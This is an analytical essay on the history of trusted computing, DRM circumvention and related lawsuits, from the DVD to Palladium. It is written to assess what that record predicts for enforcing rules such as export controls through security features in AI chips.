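# What the history of trusted computing predicts for governing AI through commercial security infrastructure

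## Roots of trust, signed software, attestation and certificates

Trusted computing is a family of techniques that use cryptographic keys in a computer's hardware to establish what software the computer runs and, in some designs, to restrict it. It developed around the personal computer in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Its best-known product is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or firmware component that stores keys and records which software a computer started. Related technologies include Secure Boot, a firmware check that lets a computer start only software signed with an accepted key; digital rights management (DRM), which limits how a buyer can copy, play or use a digital work; and the certificates a web browser uses to check that it has reached the right site.

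Companies adopted roots of trust, signed software, attestation and certificates for ordinary commercial reasons, to deal with stolen laptops, viruses, card fraud and pirated films. All four technologies also came to be used to control what people may do with their own machines. Here, a *control function* is any use of a security feature to enforce someone else's rule on the device's owner. *Repurposing* means giving an already deployed feature a control function that its buyers did not adopt it for. The subject is topical again because AI chips contain descendants of these technologies, and governments, researchers and chip makers are using them, or proposing to use them, to enforce export controls and other rules on AI.

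### Hashes, signatures and certificate chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash, that serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. Changing one character of the file produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to run the function backwards or to find two files with the same hash. A hash only identifies a program, and even a virus has one. Seth Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, an analysis for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, stressed that a hash tells programs apart "without conveying any sort of value judgment".

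To make digital signatures, a person or company generates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The private key turns the hash of a document into a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document and the key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved exactly these bytes. It does not identify the signer, and a thief who copies the key can make equally valid signatures. A large quantum computer could also break the signature schemes now in common use. Trusted Computing Group, the consortium that writes the TPM standard, has started to prepare for this. Its *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists a March 2026 version as the latest, and Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* describes a companion profile that sets minimum requirements for chips with quantum-resistant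 algorithms.

A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. The signer is a certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose signature browsers or devices accept. Certificates form chains. For example, an intermediate authority signs a bank's certificate, and a root authority signs the intermediate authority's certificate. No higher authority vouches for the root. The browser accepts it because the browser's maker included its key in a list that came with the browser, so whoever edits that list decides whose signatures the browser accepts for all its users. This system of certificates and authorities, called public key infrastructure (PKI), also needs revocation, the withdrawal of trust from a key, certificate or program that was once acceptable.

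Every system in this history relies on a root of trust, the hardware or key that all later checks depend on and that nothing else checks. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) describes roots as elements "that must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". A manufacturer can certify how it built a root, and outside experts can evaluate the design, but a buyer cannot test from the running machine whether the root behaves properly. Before 2025, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025), users and administrators could only assume that a TPM was working correctly. The new specification lets them verify which firmware the TPM is running, but they still have to trust the hardware under that firmware.

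### Refusing, recording and proving

Trusted computing can block unapproved software from starting, record what started, and prove that record to a remote party. Discussions often conflate these three functions, which have quite different consequences.

With Secure Boot, the firmware holds a list of accepted keys and checks the next program's signature against it before handing over control. If the check fails, the program does not start. The machine performs this check itself, without a network connection or an outside party.

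During measured boot, each program computes the hash of the next one (its "measurement"), sends it to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to be recorded, and then starts the next program whatever the hash is. The Trusted Computing Group's philosophy is that a machine may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must report that state accurately. Norbert Pohlmann, of the Institute for Internet Security in Gelsenkirchen, says it is a common misconception that TPMs measure, monitor or control anything. The PC's software takes the measurements, and the chip cannot reset the PC or block access to its memory.

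Remote attestation gives a distant party proof of what a device is and what it runs. The device's hardware signs a statement of these facts and sends it to that party, which decides how to respond. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives the example of a bank's system that refuses to transact with any machine not known to be in a good state. A chip that blocks nothing itself can therefore still lead to a refusal, because someone else's server acts on the signed statement.

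Suppose a software maker signs a bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, and a researcher later finds a security hole in it. Secure Boot will keep starting the faulty version until someone revokes it, because its signature is still valid. Measured boot also starts it, but records exactly which version ran, so a company that requires attestation from its laptops can immediately keep the affected ones off its network. The Trusted Computing Group suggests recording both the signer and the hash of a piece of code, because the signer's name alone does not distinguish good releases from bad ones.

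The TPM can also use the record without involving an outside party. In *sealed storage*, it releases a key only if the current measurements match those recorded when the key was locked. Schoen gives the example of a private diary. If a worm mails the encrypted file to strangers, they cannot read it, because the file opens only on the original computer, in the program that wrote it. For the same reason, the diarist cannot open it in a rival program.

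### A worked example

A TPM keeps its record in registers called platform configuration registers. Software cannot write a chosen value into such a register. Apart from a reset, the only operation available is to *extend* it:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

The hash takes the two inputs joined end to end. Real values run to dozens of digits, so the example below replaces the hash with simple arithmetic that multiplies the old value by 37, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The computer starts in three stages, firmware, bootloader and kernel (the core of the operating system), with measurements of 412, 158 and 871. In the last column, an attacker has altered the bootloader, which changes its measurement to 630.

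| Step | Measurement | Register, original software | Register, altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power on | none | 000 | 000 |
| Root code measures the firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Firmware measures the bootloader | 158 (altered: 630) | 402 | 874 |
| Bootloader measures the kernel | 871 | 745 | 209 |

The kernel is identical in both runs, but the final values differ because each value feeds into the next. Order also matters, so measuring the kernel before the bootloader would give 413. The firmware recorded the altered bootloader before running it, so the bootloader cannot erase its own entry. In *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of their guide to the TPM, Arthur and Challener attribute this to the one-way hash, which leaves no way to remove a measurement.

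The toy arithmetic fails here because the altered bootloader controls what goes into the register next. By reporting a false kernel measurement of 407, it could bring the total back to 745 (874 × 37 + 407 = 32,745). With SHA-256, the best known way to find such a number is to guess, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

Suppose a remote server needs to check what this computer started. It sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before, such as 5519. The TPM signs a short statement, which the standard calls a quote, containing the register value, 745, the challenge, 5519, and details such as how often the machine has restarted. The server checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the signing key back to the TPM's manufacturer, which vouches that the key is inside a genuine chip. Finally, the server checks that the quote contains the challenge it just sent,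 which prevents an attacker from reusing a good quote saved yesterday.

The attacker also cannot write a false quote and have the TPM sign it. Every genuine quote begins with a reserved marker. Under the Trusted Computing Group's rules, the attestation key signs only hashes that the TPM has computed itself, and the TPM first checks that data from outside does not begin with that marker.

A fresh challenge shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may have generated the measured values long before signing them. If a computer starts cleanly at eight and an intruder takes over the running kernel at nine, a quote signed at ten will still contain 745, the value recorded at startup.

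The server now knows that a genuine TPM holds the number 745, but it can interpret that number only if it already has *reference values*, the known-good measurements to compare it with. A routine kernel update changes the number, just as an attack does. If each of the three stages has ten acceptable versions, there are a thousand acceptable final values. To keep this manageable, the computer also stores a plain log of the separate measurements. The server recomputes the register from the log. If the result matches the signed value, the log is complete and unaltered, and the server needs only thirty reference values to judge it. Somebody still has to supply those thirty values and keep them current. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2024), a draft format for such lists, names manufacturers, distributors and device owners as possible suppliers. Few of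 them have published usable lists, which later strongly influenced how devices were checked.

### Whose machine, whose rule

Suppose the laptop in the example belongs to a hospital that also runs the server. Hospital staff chose the reference values, and a mismatch means someone has tampered with hospital property. Now suppose the laptop belongs to a film viewer and the server to a distributor. The reference values list the players the distributor approves, and a mismatch may mean only that the viewer chose to install a different one. The chip carries out the same operations in both cases and could produce the same quote.

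The same mechanism can therefore protect an owner from attackers or a third party from the owner. Its effect depends on who holds the keys and who sets the policy, and therefore on whether the owner can change either. This is true of both attestation and Secure Boot. An owner who can edit the firmware key list can use it to keep out malware, but if only the vendor can edit the list, the vendor can also use it to block any other software it doesn't want on the machine.

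Schoen traced the problem to the TPM's design, which lets an owner switch attestation off but not make the chip attest to anything other than the machine's actual state. He argued that this restriction helps the owner only when the party requesting attestation shares the owner's interests. His example was the online banks that then "required" Microsoft's browser. Customers with other browsers set them to identify themselves as Internet Explorer, and the bank could not tell. With attestation, it could. Some developers of the technology replied that attestation is voluntary because anyone may decline it. Schoen thought this unrealistic, because if enough services require attestation, declining means going without them. The strength of his argument depends on how much users lose by refusing, which varies from case to case and can be observed.

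Schoen also proposed a remedy, Owner Override, which would let an owner physically present at the machine order it to attest to a state of the owner's choosing. A virus could not give that order, so a distant party would still learn of changes made without the owner's knowledge, while the owner could keep deliberate changes private. Freedom to Tinker's *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003), a post on a technology-policy blog, judged that the change would prevent most of the loss of control and keep most of the security. Schoen acknowledged that it would remove protection against cheating in network games and that distributed computing projects could no longer rely on results from strangers' machines. The consortium's member companies resisted the idea, according to Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, although the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Design, Implementation, and Usage Principles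 (Best Practices)* lists "owner control" among the things its work should preserve.

Schoen was right about the mechanism, but his remedy of letting owners falsify attestations cannot serve everyone. An attestation that the owner can falsify is worthless to anyone who distrusts the owner, such as a film studio or, in the case of AI chips, an export-control agency. No compromise can let the owner override the attestation and still assure the agency that it is true.

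Distrust of the owner is not always sinister. Birkholz and colleagues treat it as an ordinary requirement that in many cases, such as mobile phones and login devices, the user or owner must not be able to extract the attestation keys. If the owner can copy a key, so can malware with the owner's privileges. They also describe a manufacturer that ships a machine-learning model inside a product and wants to hide the model from attackers, who may include the customer. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read, apply the same idea to whole programs.

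"Owner" here means whoever owns the device, who may not be the person using it. An employer that restricts its own laptops is setting policy for its own property, which is not a control function in the sense used here.

### The question and the four outcomes

This section covers what happened when security features that people had bought for their own protection acquired a control function, and whether that history tells us anything about AI chips. DRM is an imperfect example because film and music companies meant it to restrict buyers from the start. It is still a useful comparison, since it shows what control looks like without repurposing. The question about AI chips is harder because the historical record covers mostly households and offices. It may apply poorly to a company with a hundred thousand AI accelerators, which is a very different owner from a household with one PC.

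One early critic, EFF (2004), predicted in comments on the consortium's design principles that widespread TPMs would do harm by shifting the balance of power within the personal computer and by creating new threats to competition and interoperability. Forecasts like these can only be tested against outcomes that might not have happened, and the histories that follow track four such outcomes.

| Outcome | Present if | Absent if |
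|---|---|---|
| Backlash | Opposition to the control function makes its sponsor delay, change or withdraw it, or costs the sponsor sales or legal standing | People complain, and the sponsor's plans and sales go on as before |
| Circumvention | People subject to the rule do what it forbids, in practice, by defeating the feature on devices that have it | Attacks stay in the laboratory, or cost more than breaking the rule is worth |
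| Lock-in | Leaving a supplier or key holder is costly *because of* the security feature | Owners can install another key or move to a rival without losing data or access |
| Coverage gap | A substantial share of the devices, users or uses that the rule is meant for lies outside the control's reach | The control reaches nearly all of them |

Circumvention, such as sending a forged quote, is easy to confuse with a coverage gap, such as a computer without a TPM in a system that relies on TPMs. They need different remedies, because new hardware closes the coverage gap but doesn't stop a forgery technique that also works on new hardware. Attributing lock-in to keys requires care, because customers stay with large suppliers for many reasons unrelated to keys, including price and habit.

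Some of these outcomes are also harder to rule out than others. A backlash is public almost by definition, and a count of devices can reveal a coverage gap. But successful circumvention may leave no trace, particularly when the people who manage it have a financial reason to keep quiet. "No known circumvention" is therefore a weaker finding than "no backlash", especially when few outsiders have had the chance to examine the control.

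## Copy protection from DVDs to streaming, 1996 to the 2020s

People who break copy protection tend to publish the result, so its record of circumvention is much fuller than those of the other technologies in this history. The record begins with the DVD, which went on sale in 1996. Most of the systems that followed failed to stop copying. A few worked for years, and they are a better guide to other control functions than the failures.

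### A key in the buyer's living room

Ordinary encryption protects two parties from a third. A bank and its customer both have the key, and an eavesdropper doesn't. With DRM, a studio sells an encrypted film to the same person it wants to stop from copying it. That person's player must contain the key to play the film, so the studio can only hide the key inside the player. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, admitted this in his open letter *Thoughts on Music* (2007): "There is no theory of protecting content other than keeping secrets."

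The DVD's encryption, the Content Scramble System, was broken after three years. It gave each licensed maker of players a key, and any maker's key could decrypt any disc. In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. They had the key from a software player whose maker had hidden it badly. Because the cipher was weak and its keys were only 40 bits long, other people soon worked out many more keys. The licensing body could leave a compromised key off future discs, but leaving off so many would have stopped a large share of the world's players from playing new discs.

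The DVD prospered anyway. Three years later, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and two fellow Microsoft engineers, said that scrambled discs had "succeeded beyond the wildest expectations of the industry". DeCSS let people at home bypass the scrambling, but manufacturers such as Panasonic and Philips still needed a licence to build a legal player. The licence required them to leave out copying features and to respect the regional codes that stopped an American disc from playing in Europe.

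### One copy is enough

The four engineers presented their paper at a workshop in 2002, and it became the standard explanation of why DRM fails. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people pass on copies, from swapping discs with friends to using file-sharing services such as Napster. (The word now means hidden websites.) They assumed that some users will get any widely sold work in a form they can copy, that users will copy a work if they can and want to, and that fast connections link users to one another.

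On those assumptions, the average buyer's skill hardly matters, because once one buyer defeats a film's protection, everyone else can download the copy. If each of five million buyers independently has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, the chance that none of them does is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%.

Sometimes the method for breaking the protection also spreads, as a program that opens other people's discs. Biddle and colleagues called a system weak against "break-once, break everywhere" attacks if what someone learns from breaking one player works on the rest, and DVD scrambling was their prime example. Giving every player different secrets fixes that weakness, but a film that has already been decrypted still plays on any device.

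Later retellings often omit the engineers' conditions. They argued that even sophisticated DRM fails if a perfectly efficient network links everyone, but that even weak DRM works well if people share only within small, isolated groups. They excluded military and industrial secrets, which few people ever hold. They also thought goods sold to corporations were safer, because corporations mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. In the mass market, they argued, a locked song is worth less to a buyer than the free copy it competes with, so a vendor will probably earn more by selling it unlocked. At the time, their employer was developing Palladium, a plan to hide keys in PC hardware.

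### Replacing the keys

The companies behind Blu-ray and its rival HD DVD responded to DeCSS by making keys replaceable. Under their system, AACS, newly pressed discs could block a compromised player without affecting other players. Starting in December 2006, hobbyists recovered keys from software players on PCs, and in February 2007 one of them published a key that could decrypt every disc then on sale.

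The licensing body sent legal notices to websites that carried the key. That May, users of Digg, a news-sharing site, reposted the key so persistently that the site gave up deleting it. Revocation worked as designed. The licensing body withdrew the exposed keys, and owners of the affected software had to update it to play new films. But hobbyists reported finding the replacement key before the first discs that used it had reached the shops. Finding new keys was faster than pressing new discs, and the discs already sold could still be decrypted because nobody could re-encrypt them.

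Apple did better with music in the same years. Jobs wrote that Apple had repaired a few breaches of FairPlay, its DRM, by updating the store, the iTunes program and the iPod. Its contracts gave it only a few weeks to fix a breach before the record labels could withdraw their entire catalogues. Jobs thought quick repair would be nearly impossible if several companies each controlled part of the system, as they did with Blu-ray. He had a motive to argue this, since he was explaining why Apple would not license FairPlay to competitors, but the Blu-ray episode supports him.

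Even a single owner cannot repair every leak. Intel developed HDCP to encrypt the signal on the cable between a player and a screen. Each device had its own keys, and a player could refuse to send video to any screen on a blacklist. But all the keys came from one master key, and in September 2010 somebody published it. After Intel confirmed the key was genuine, it was clear that anyone could compute keys for made-up devices, and no blacklist could include them in advance. The practical damage was small because people could already copy films from discs. Intel threatened to sue anyone who used the key to build unlicensed equipment, and manufacturers kept putting HDCP in televisions.

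### Consoles and streaming services

Game consoles fit the darknet argument less well than films do. A copied film plays anywhere, but every player of a copied console game needs a console whose checks have been defeated. Biddle and colleagues partly anticipated this when they judged that tying software to a machine was easier than protecting a film, because it requires tamper resistance but no hidden secrets. They added, however, that people had broken every such scheme so far. Console makers also run the online services that many games depend on, and they ban modified machines from them.

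The copy protection on Sony's PlayStation 3, on sale from 2006, was not broken until 2010. That December, researchers announced that Sony had made a mistake in generating its digital signatures, which let them calculate the private key it used to sign software. Sony could not simply revoke the key, because its existing games depended on it. The researchers blamed the break partly on Sony's decision that April to remove an option to run Linux, which had kept capable hobbyists content. Owners of Microsoft's Xbox One had no practical way to run copied games during the years it was made, from 2013 to 2020. Microsoft also let them run their own programs in an official developer mode, and most of the games came out on the PC too, where copying was easier. The console's record therefore reflects both good engineering and weak demand for a break, in proportions nobody has measured.

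Streaming services moved the decision about whether a film plays from the customer's device to a remote server. When a subscriber presses play, the app asks a licence server for a key and sends a certificate that identifies the device and how well it protects keys. The server may issue a key for that film and a limited time, issue one only for a low-resolution version, or refuse. Google's Widevine and Microsoft's PlayReady both work roughly like this, and the exchange closely resembles remote attestation. If a model of television is found to leak keys, the service can stop sending it high-resolution films the same day. Disc makers could not do this, so for Ultra HD Blu-ray on PCs they tried to hide the keys better, and licensed player software relied on Intel's secure enclaves.

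These protections have not kept films off the darknet. Copies of new series routinely appear on file-sharing sites on the day of release, much as the 2002 paper would predict. The services still control their own subscribers, because downloads expire and devices must stay on the approved list. Renewable keys and servers that can refuse service therefore work well when users must keep returning to the server, but they do little to protect a file that is valuable on its own once someone has decrypted it.

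### Section 1201

In 1998 the US Congress gave these locks legal support. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. It also prohibits selling devices for circumventing such measures, or measures that protect a copyright owner's other rights, such as the right to prevent copying. The law covers weak locks too. A federal court in New York rejected the argument that DVD scrambling was too weak a cipher to qualify. The Sixth Circuit reasoned in *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2004) that if the law covered only impervious locks, it "would apply only when it is not needed".

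The law did little to stop individuals. Biddle and colleagues noted that the DeCSS code spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts despite the law, and a Norwegian court acquitted Johansen, who lived outside its jurisdiction. It was much more effective against companies. In 2004 a court ruled that 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software to the public, was breaking the law, and the company closed that year. Anyone willing to look for the tools could still copy a DVD, but no established firm could sell a DVD player with a copy button.

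Manufacturers soon tried to apply the statute to products with no connection to piracy. Lexmark, a printer maker, sold discounted toner cartridges to businesses that agreed to use them once and return them. The printer and a chip on the cartridge each calculated a code, and if the codes differed, the printer stopped working. Static Control Components sold a chip that passed this check, so that other companies could refill the cartridges. Lexmark sued in December 2002, arguing that the chip circumvented a lock on two copyrighted programs, one that ran the printer and one that estimated the remaining toner. The toner program took up only 37 or 55 bytes, depending on the printer.

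A district court ordered Static Control to stop selling the chip, but the Sixth Circuit set that order aside in October 2004. It held that the check did not control access to the printer's program, because anyone who bought the printer could read the program directly from its memory. The judges compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. They also pointed out that copyright protects the market for a program, not the market for toner.

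Static Control won, but the order had kept its chip off the market for well over a year. The reasoning also depended partly on Lexmark's failure to encrypt its program, which a more careful manufacturer could avoid. Earlier in 2004, another appeals court had protected Skylink, which made a remote control that worked with Chamberlain's garage-door openers. That court required a reasonable relationship between the access and the rights that copyright protects. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two Federal Courts of Appeals Interpret DMCA Anti-Trafficking Provision* (2004), this ruling directly conflicted with a 2001 decision in the DeCSS litigation. A small company that wanted to sell a compatible part could win under these precedents if it could afford the litigation.

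The effect on security research is harder to measure, because there is no record of the papers that researchers were afraid to write. In one known case, in 2001, the recording industry's trade association warned Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, that he might face legal action if his group presented its findings on music watermarks. The group withdrew the paper from one conference and presented it at another that August. Four years later Felten and a student, J. Alex Halderman, examined the anti-copying software on Sony BMG's compact discs. *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, their paper on that software, ends by thanking eight legal advisers and remarking that such research sadly seemed to need "a team of lawyers".

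### Sony BMG hides software on its customers' computers

Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, used two anti-copying programs on its music CDs. XCP came on 52 titles and more than 4.7 million discs, and MediaMax on 37 titles and more than 20 million discs. Both loaded themselves when someone put the disc in a Windows PC. On 31 October 2005 Mark Russinovich reported that a Sony BMG CD had put a rootkit, a program that conceals an intruder's presence, on his computer. He had found it while testing a tool for detecting rootkits.

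Halderman and Felten found that XCP's rootkit made computers more vulnerable to attack, and that both XCP and MediaMax secretly sent usage information to the vendor or the label. MediaMax installed itself even if the user declined the licence agreement. Under public pressure, Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs and offered uninstallers for both programs. But both uninstallers left a security hole that let a malicious website run any code on the customer's computer. Class-action lawsuits and government investigations followed. In 2006 the Librarian of Congress granted an exemption from section 1201 for testing copy-protected CDs with security flaws.

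This was clearly a backlash, since the sponsor withdrew the product and paid to settle lawsuits over it. Software bugs often endanger people without causing a similar reaction. Halderman and Felten thought customers were angry because they had not expected a music CD to contain software at all, and because much of the harm was deliberate. They also blamed the vendors' incentives. The vendors were start-ups with little reputation to lose, and they wanted their software on as many computers as possible so that they could sell the installed base to other labels.

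The problem had a technical cause more basic than bad management. An owner can delete any ordinary program, so a program meant to restrict the owner has to hide or resist deletion, as malware does. Halderman and Felten concluded that the more effective such DRM is, the less able the owner may be to defend the computer against unrelated threats. The discs could not have stopped file sharing anyway, because a single unprotected copy would have supplied everyone. Halderman and Felten thought the label's realistic aims were to discourage copying between friends and to control uses such as transferring songs to an iPod, which it might then charge for. Another part of Sony sold music players that competed with Apple's.

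### Apple's music store and the labels' escape from it

When Apple negotiated its first music licences, the labels insisted on copy protection. As a result, the iPod was the only portable player that could play songs from the iTunes Store, and it couldn't play protected songs from other stores. By early January 2007 Apple had 85% of US online music sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jobs to DRM* (2007). That month Norway's consumer ombudsman declared FairPlay, Apple's copy protection system, illegal, and in February Jobs published his letter on copy protection.

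In it Jobs denied that anyone was locked in. Apple had sold 90 million iPods and 2 billion songs, or 22 songs per iPod. A typical iPod held 1,000 songs and was nearly full, so under 3% of its music was protected. This argument works well for the average customer but poorly for heavy buyers, because the average spreads their purchases over people who bought nothing. Someone with 500 songs bought at 99 cents each would have left $495 worth of music behind by moving to another player. Apple soon set a price for removing the protection. When EMI became the first big label to drop DRM on iTunes, in May 2007, customers could convert songs they already owned for 30 cents each, as Apple (2007) announced. At that rate, converting 500 songs would cost $150, although the fee also bought better sound.

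By selling only protected files, the labels had locked themselves in too. The only protected files an iPod could play were Apple's, so a label that wanted to reach iPod owners online had to sell through Apple at its single price of 99 cents. An iPod could play unprotected files from any shop, and by early 2008 all four major labels were selling them through Amazon. In January 2009 the three that still sold only protected files on iTunes began selling unprotected ones there. TV Technology's *Apple iTunes removes copy protection* reported that Apple abandoned its uniform price in return. Apple's *Changes Coming to the iTunes Store* (2009) listed new prices of 69 cents, 99 cents and $1.29.

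The labels gave up little by dropping DRM, because it had covered so little of their music. By Jobs's figures, they sold fewer than 2 billion protected songs online in 2006 and more than 20 billion unprotected ones on CD, so over 90% of the songs they sold had no protection. Bargaining power probably mattered more to the decision than piracy or public complaint. Geist (2009), in *Apple Drops DRM For iTunes Music*, observed that the industry kept lobbying for anti-circumvention laws while abandoning the locks those laws protected. DRM later returned to music with subscription streaming, where customers pay for access and expect to lose it when they stop paying.

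In 2014, a jury heard a lock-in case against Apple. iPod buyers claimed that FairPlay had shut out competing stores and raised the price of iPods, and they sought $350 million in damages, which the court could triple. According to Fortune (2014), a former Apple engineer named Schultz testified to having written a part of FairPlay that blocked songs from competitors' stores. The jury found for Apple that December. FairPlay did make it harder for customers to leave, but the buyers failed to establish that this was illegal.

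### What delay is worth

If a product earns most of its revenue in its first weeks, DRM that holds for those weeks may pay for itself even if it is broken later. The best evidence comes from Denuvo, which publishers add to PC games to make them harder to copy. William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released between 2014 and 2022 on Steam, the largest PC game store. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, he found that a crack in the first week cost about 20% of revenue, and a crack after six weeks about 5%. After twelve weeks, a crack made practically no difference, according to heise online's *Games*, and Volckmann concluded that publishers could then remove the protection at minimal loss.

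Volckmann had no sales figures, so he estimated them from user reviews and player counts. Reports of the average loss he estimated also differ, with heise online giving 15% and Slashdot 19%. He found that expensive or well-reviewed games were not cracked any faster, which counts against the objection that hackers might choose particular kinds of games. A more serious limitation is that every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the comparison shows what a publisher loses when the protection fails early, but not how many customers refused to buy a game because it was protected.

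Zhang's *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* includes those customers in its measurement of music sales, comparing sales as the four major labels removed DRM from their catalogues at different times. Digital sales rose by 10% on average after removal. Low-selling albums gained 40%, and top sellers gained nothing. The labels chose their own dates, and the unprotected files on iTunes also sounded better, so removing DRM may not explain the whole increase. Still, the result agrees with what Biddle and colleagues predicted in 2002. It is also compatible with Volckmann's result, because music DRM kept almost nothing off the darknet and the labels lost nothing by removing it, whereas Denuvo often kept a new and expensive game unavailable there for weeks.

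That advantage shrank in 2026. According to InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, hackers cracked six protected games within a day in early September. Most were old, but a hacker known as voices38 had cracked *Pragmata*, a new release, in only a month, and someone cracked another new game almost as soon as it appeared on Steam. A separate bypass requires players to switch off some of Windows' security features, which makes their computers less secure.

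In September, Denuvo sued voices38 over cracks for 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). Later that month, the group behind the Windows bypass shut down after a member cited legal action as a concern, as TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported. McNally's *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* (2026) noted that to pursue its suit, Denuvo first had to find out who voices38 was.

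## The Trusted Computing alliance and the first backlash, 1999 to 2007

The four Microsoft engineers who explained why DRM fails also worked on Palladium. By then, two attempts to put contentious security features into chips had already failed.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls while still letting police listen. Every chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. At the start of a call, the phone sent a block of data containing that call's key. Police with a warrant could get both halves of the chip's key and unlock the block. Civil-liberties groups and software companies objected, and few people outside government bought the phones. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that callers could keep police from getting the call's key. The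 receiving chip tested the block with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a caller could try random blocks until one passed. The government gave up on the chip within a few years.

Unlike Clipper, which was a control function from the start, Intel's processor serial number had a commercial purpose. Each Pentium III processor, on sale from early 1999, carried a unique number that software could read. Intel promoted it as a way to identify online shoppers and help companies keep track of their PCs. Privacy groups called for a boycott because websites could use the number to follow people around the internet. Intel promised to switch the number off by default, and in 2000 it said that its next processor would not have one. Protest is by far the most likely reason Intel dropped the number, since the feature was cheap, already worked and required no changes to existing software.

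### The alliance and its chip

In October 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft announced the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), which wrote the first TPM standard. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist and the technology's best-known critic, wrote in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that Intel had planned to put similar functions inside its processors, and that the reaction to the serial number seemed to have made the company look for "safety in numbers". He gave no evidence about Intel's reasons.

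In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002), IBM researcher David Safford described a more ordinary motive for the company. He wrote that IBM already sold PCs with a security chip that did the work of a smart card without needing a card or a reader. Other manufacturers were developing similar chips, and they all wanted one standard. By May 2002, customers could buy IBM ThinkPad laptops with a TPM made by Atmel.

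These TPMs could protect the owner's keys and files but were of little use for proving anything to strangers. A stranger needs someone to vouch that the chip is genuine, and the standard gave each chip a unique *endorsement key* for this purpose. The manufacturer was supposed to record the public half of the key, but Safford wrote that IBM had never recorded any because no customer had asked.

The standard attracted little attention until June 2002, when Anderson circulated a paper about it. The New York Times covered the paper in *Fears of Misuse of Encryption System Are Voiced* and quoted his warning that the standard would favour established companies and penalise challengers. In April 2003 a new consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, replaced the alliance and took over its specifications.

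### Palladium

Microsoft revealed Palladium in a Newsweek article the same month Anderson's paper appeared. Peter Biddle, one of the darknet engineers, had begun the work in 1997 as a way to protect films and music on PCs. Bill Gates later said Microsoft "came at this thinking about music" but found e-mail and documents more interesting. In January 2003 Microsoft renamed the project the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base, citing another company's rights to the old name.

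The project addressed a real weakness of Windows, which is that a malicious program that takes over the operating system can read everything else on the computer. Microsoft could not make all of Windows trustworthy, and customers would not give up their existing programs. It therefore planned to run a second, much smaller system beside Windows, with its own kernel, called the *nexus*. Microsoft (2003) described how the parts would work together. For a bank's payment program, the steps would be roughly these:

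1. The bank's programmers divide the program in two. Most of it runs in Windows as before, and a small part, called an agent, handles the secrets.
2. The processor sets aside memory for the agent that no other program can read, including Windows.
3. What the customer types travels to the agent by a protected path, and the agent displays the payment details on a protected part of the screen. Spyware in Windows can neither record the typing nor alter the amount shown.
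4. The agent keeps the customer's account key in sealed storage, so that other programs cannot open it.
5. The hardware signs a statement of which nexus and agent are running, and the bank's server checks it before accepting the payment.

The small kernel also made attestation more practical, because the bank would need reference values only for one nexus and its own agent, whereas an attestation of all of Windows would change with every driver and update. But the design required changes to the processor, chipset, USB connections and graphics hardware, and a new version of the TPM. Software makers would also have to rewrite any program they wanted to protect.

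### What the critics argued

Anderson's most developed argument was about lock-in. Anderson, in *Cryptography and Competition Policy*, reasoned as follows:

1. A software company's customers are worth about as much to it as it would cost them to switch to a competitor. If they were worth more, a competitor could afford to pay them to switch. If they were worth less, the company could raise its prices.
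2. A firm that leaves Microsoft Office must retrain its staff, install new programs and convert its files.
3. With trusted computing, Office could encrypt files so that only approved programs could open them, and the firm might have no way to convert them.
4. Even if a way existed, many of the firm's files would come from other organisations, which could attach restrictions of their own. The firm would need their permission too.
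5. Switching would therefore cost much more, and Microsoft could charge much more.

Suppose that switching costs a firm $500 per employee, and that locked files would add another $500. Microsoft could then charge up to $1,000 per employee before switching became worthwhile. Anderson's own example was a law firm that must keep confidential papers from perhaps a thousand clients for years in case one of them sues. Some clients would refuse permission to move their papers, so the firm would have to keep a Windows system running for those papers.

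The weak point in Anderson's argument is its assumption that document restrictions would become nearly universal. He doubted that most companies and governments would gain much from them, because similar controls had got in the way of useful work at armies and agencies. He also remarked in a footnote that a law firm would be taking a risk by accepting restricted papers.

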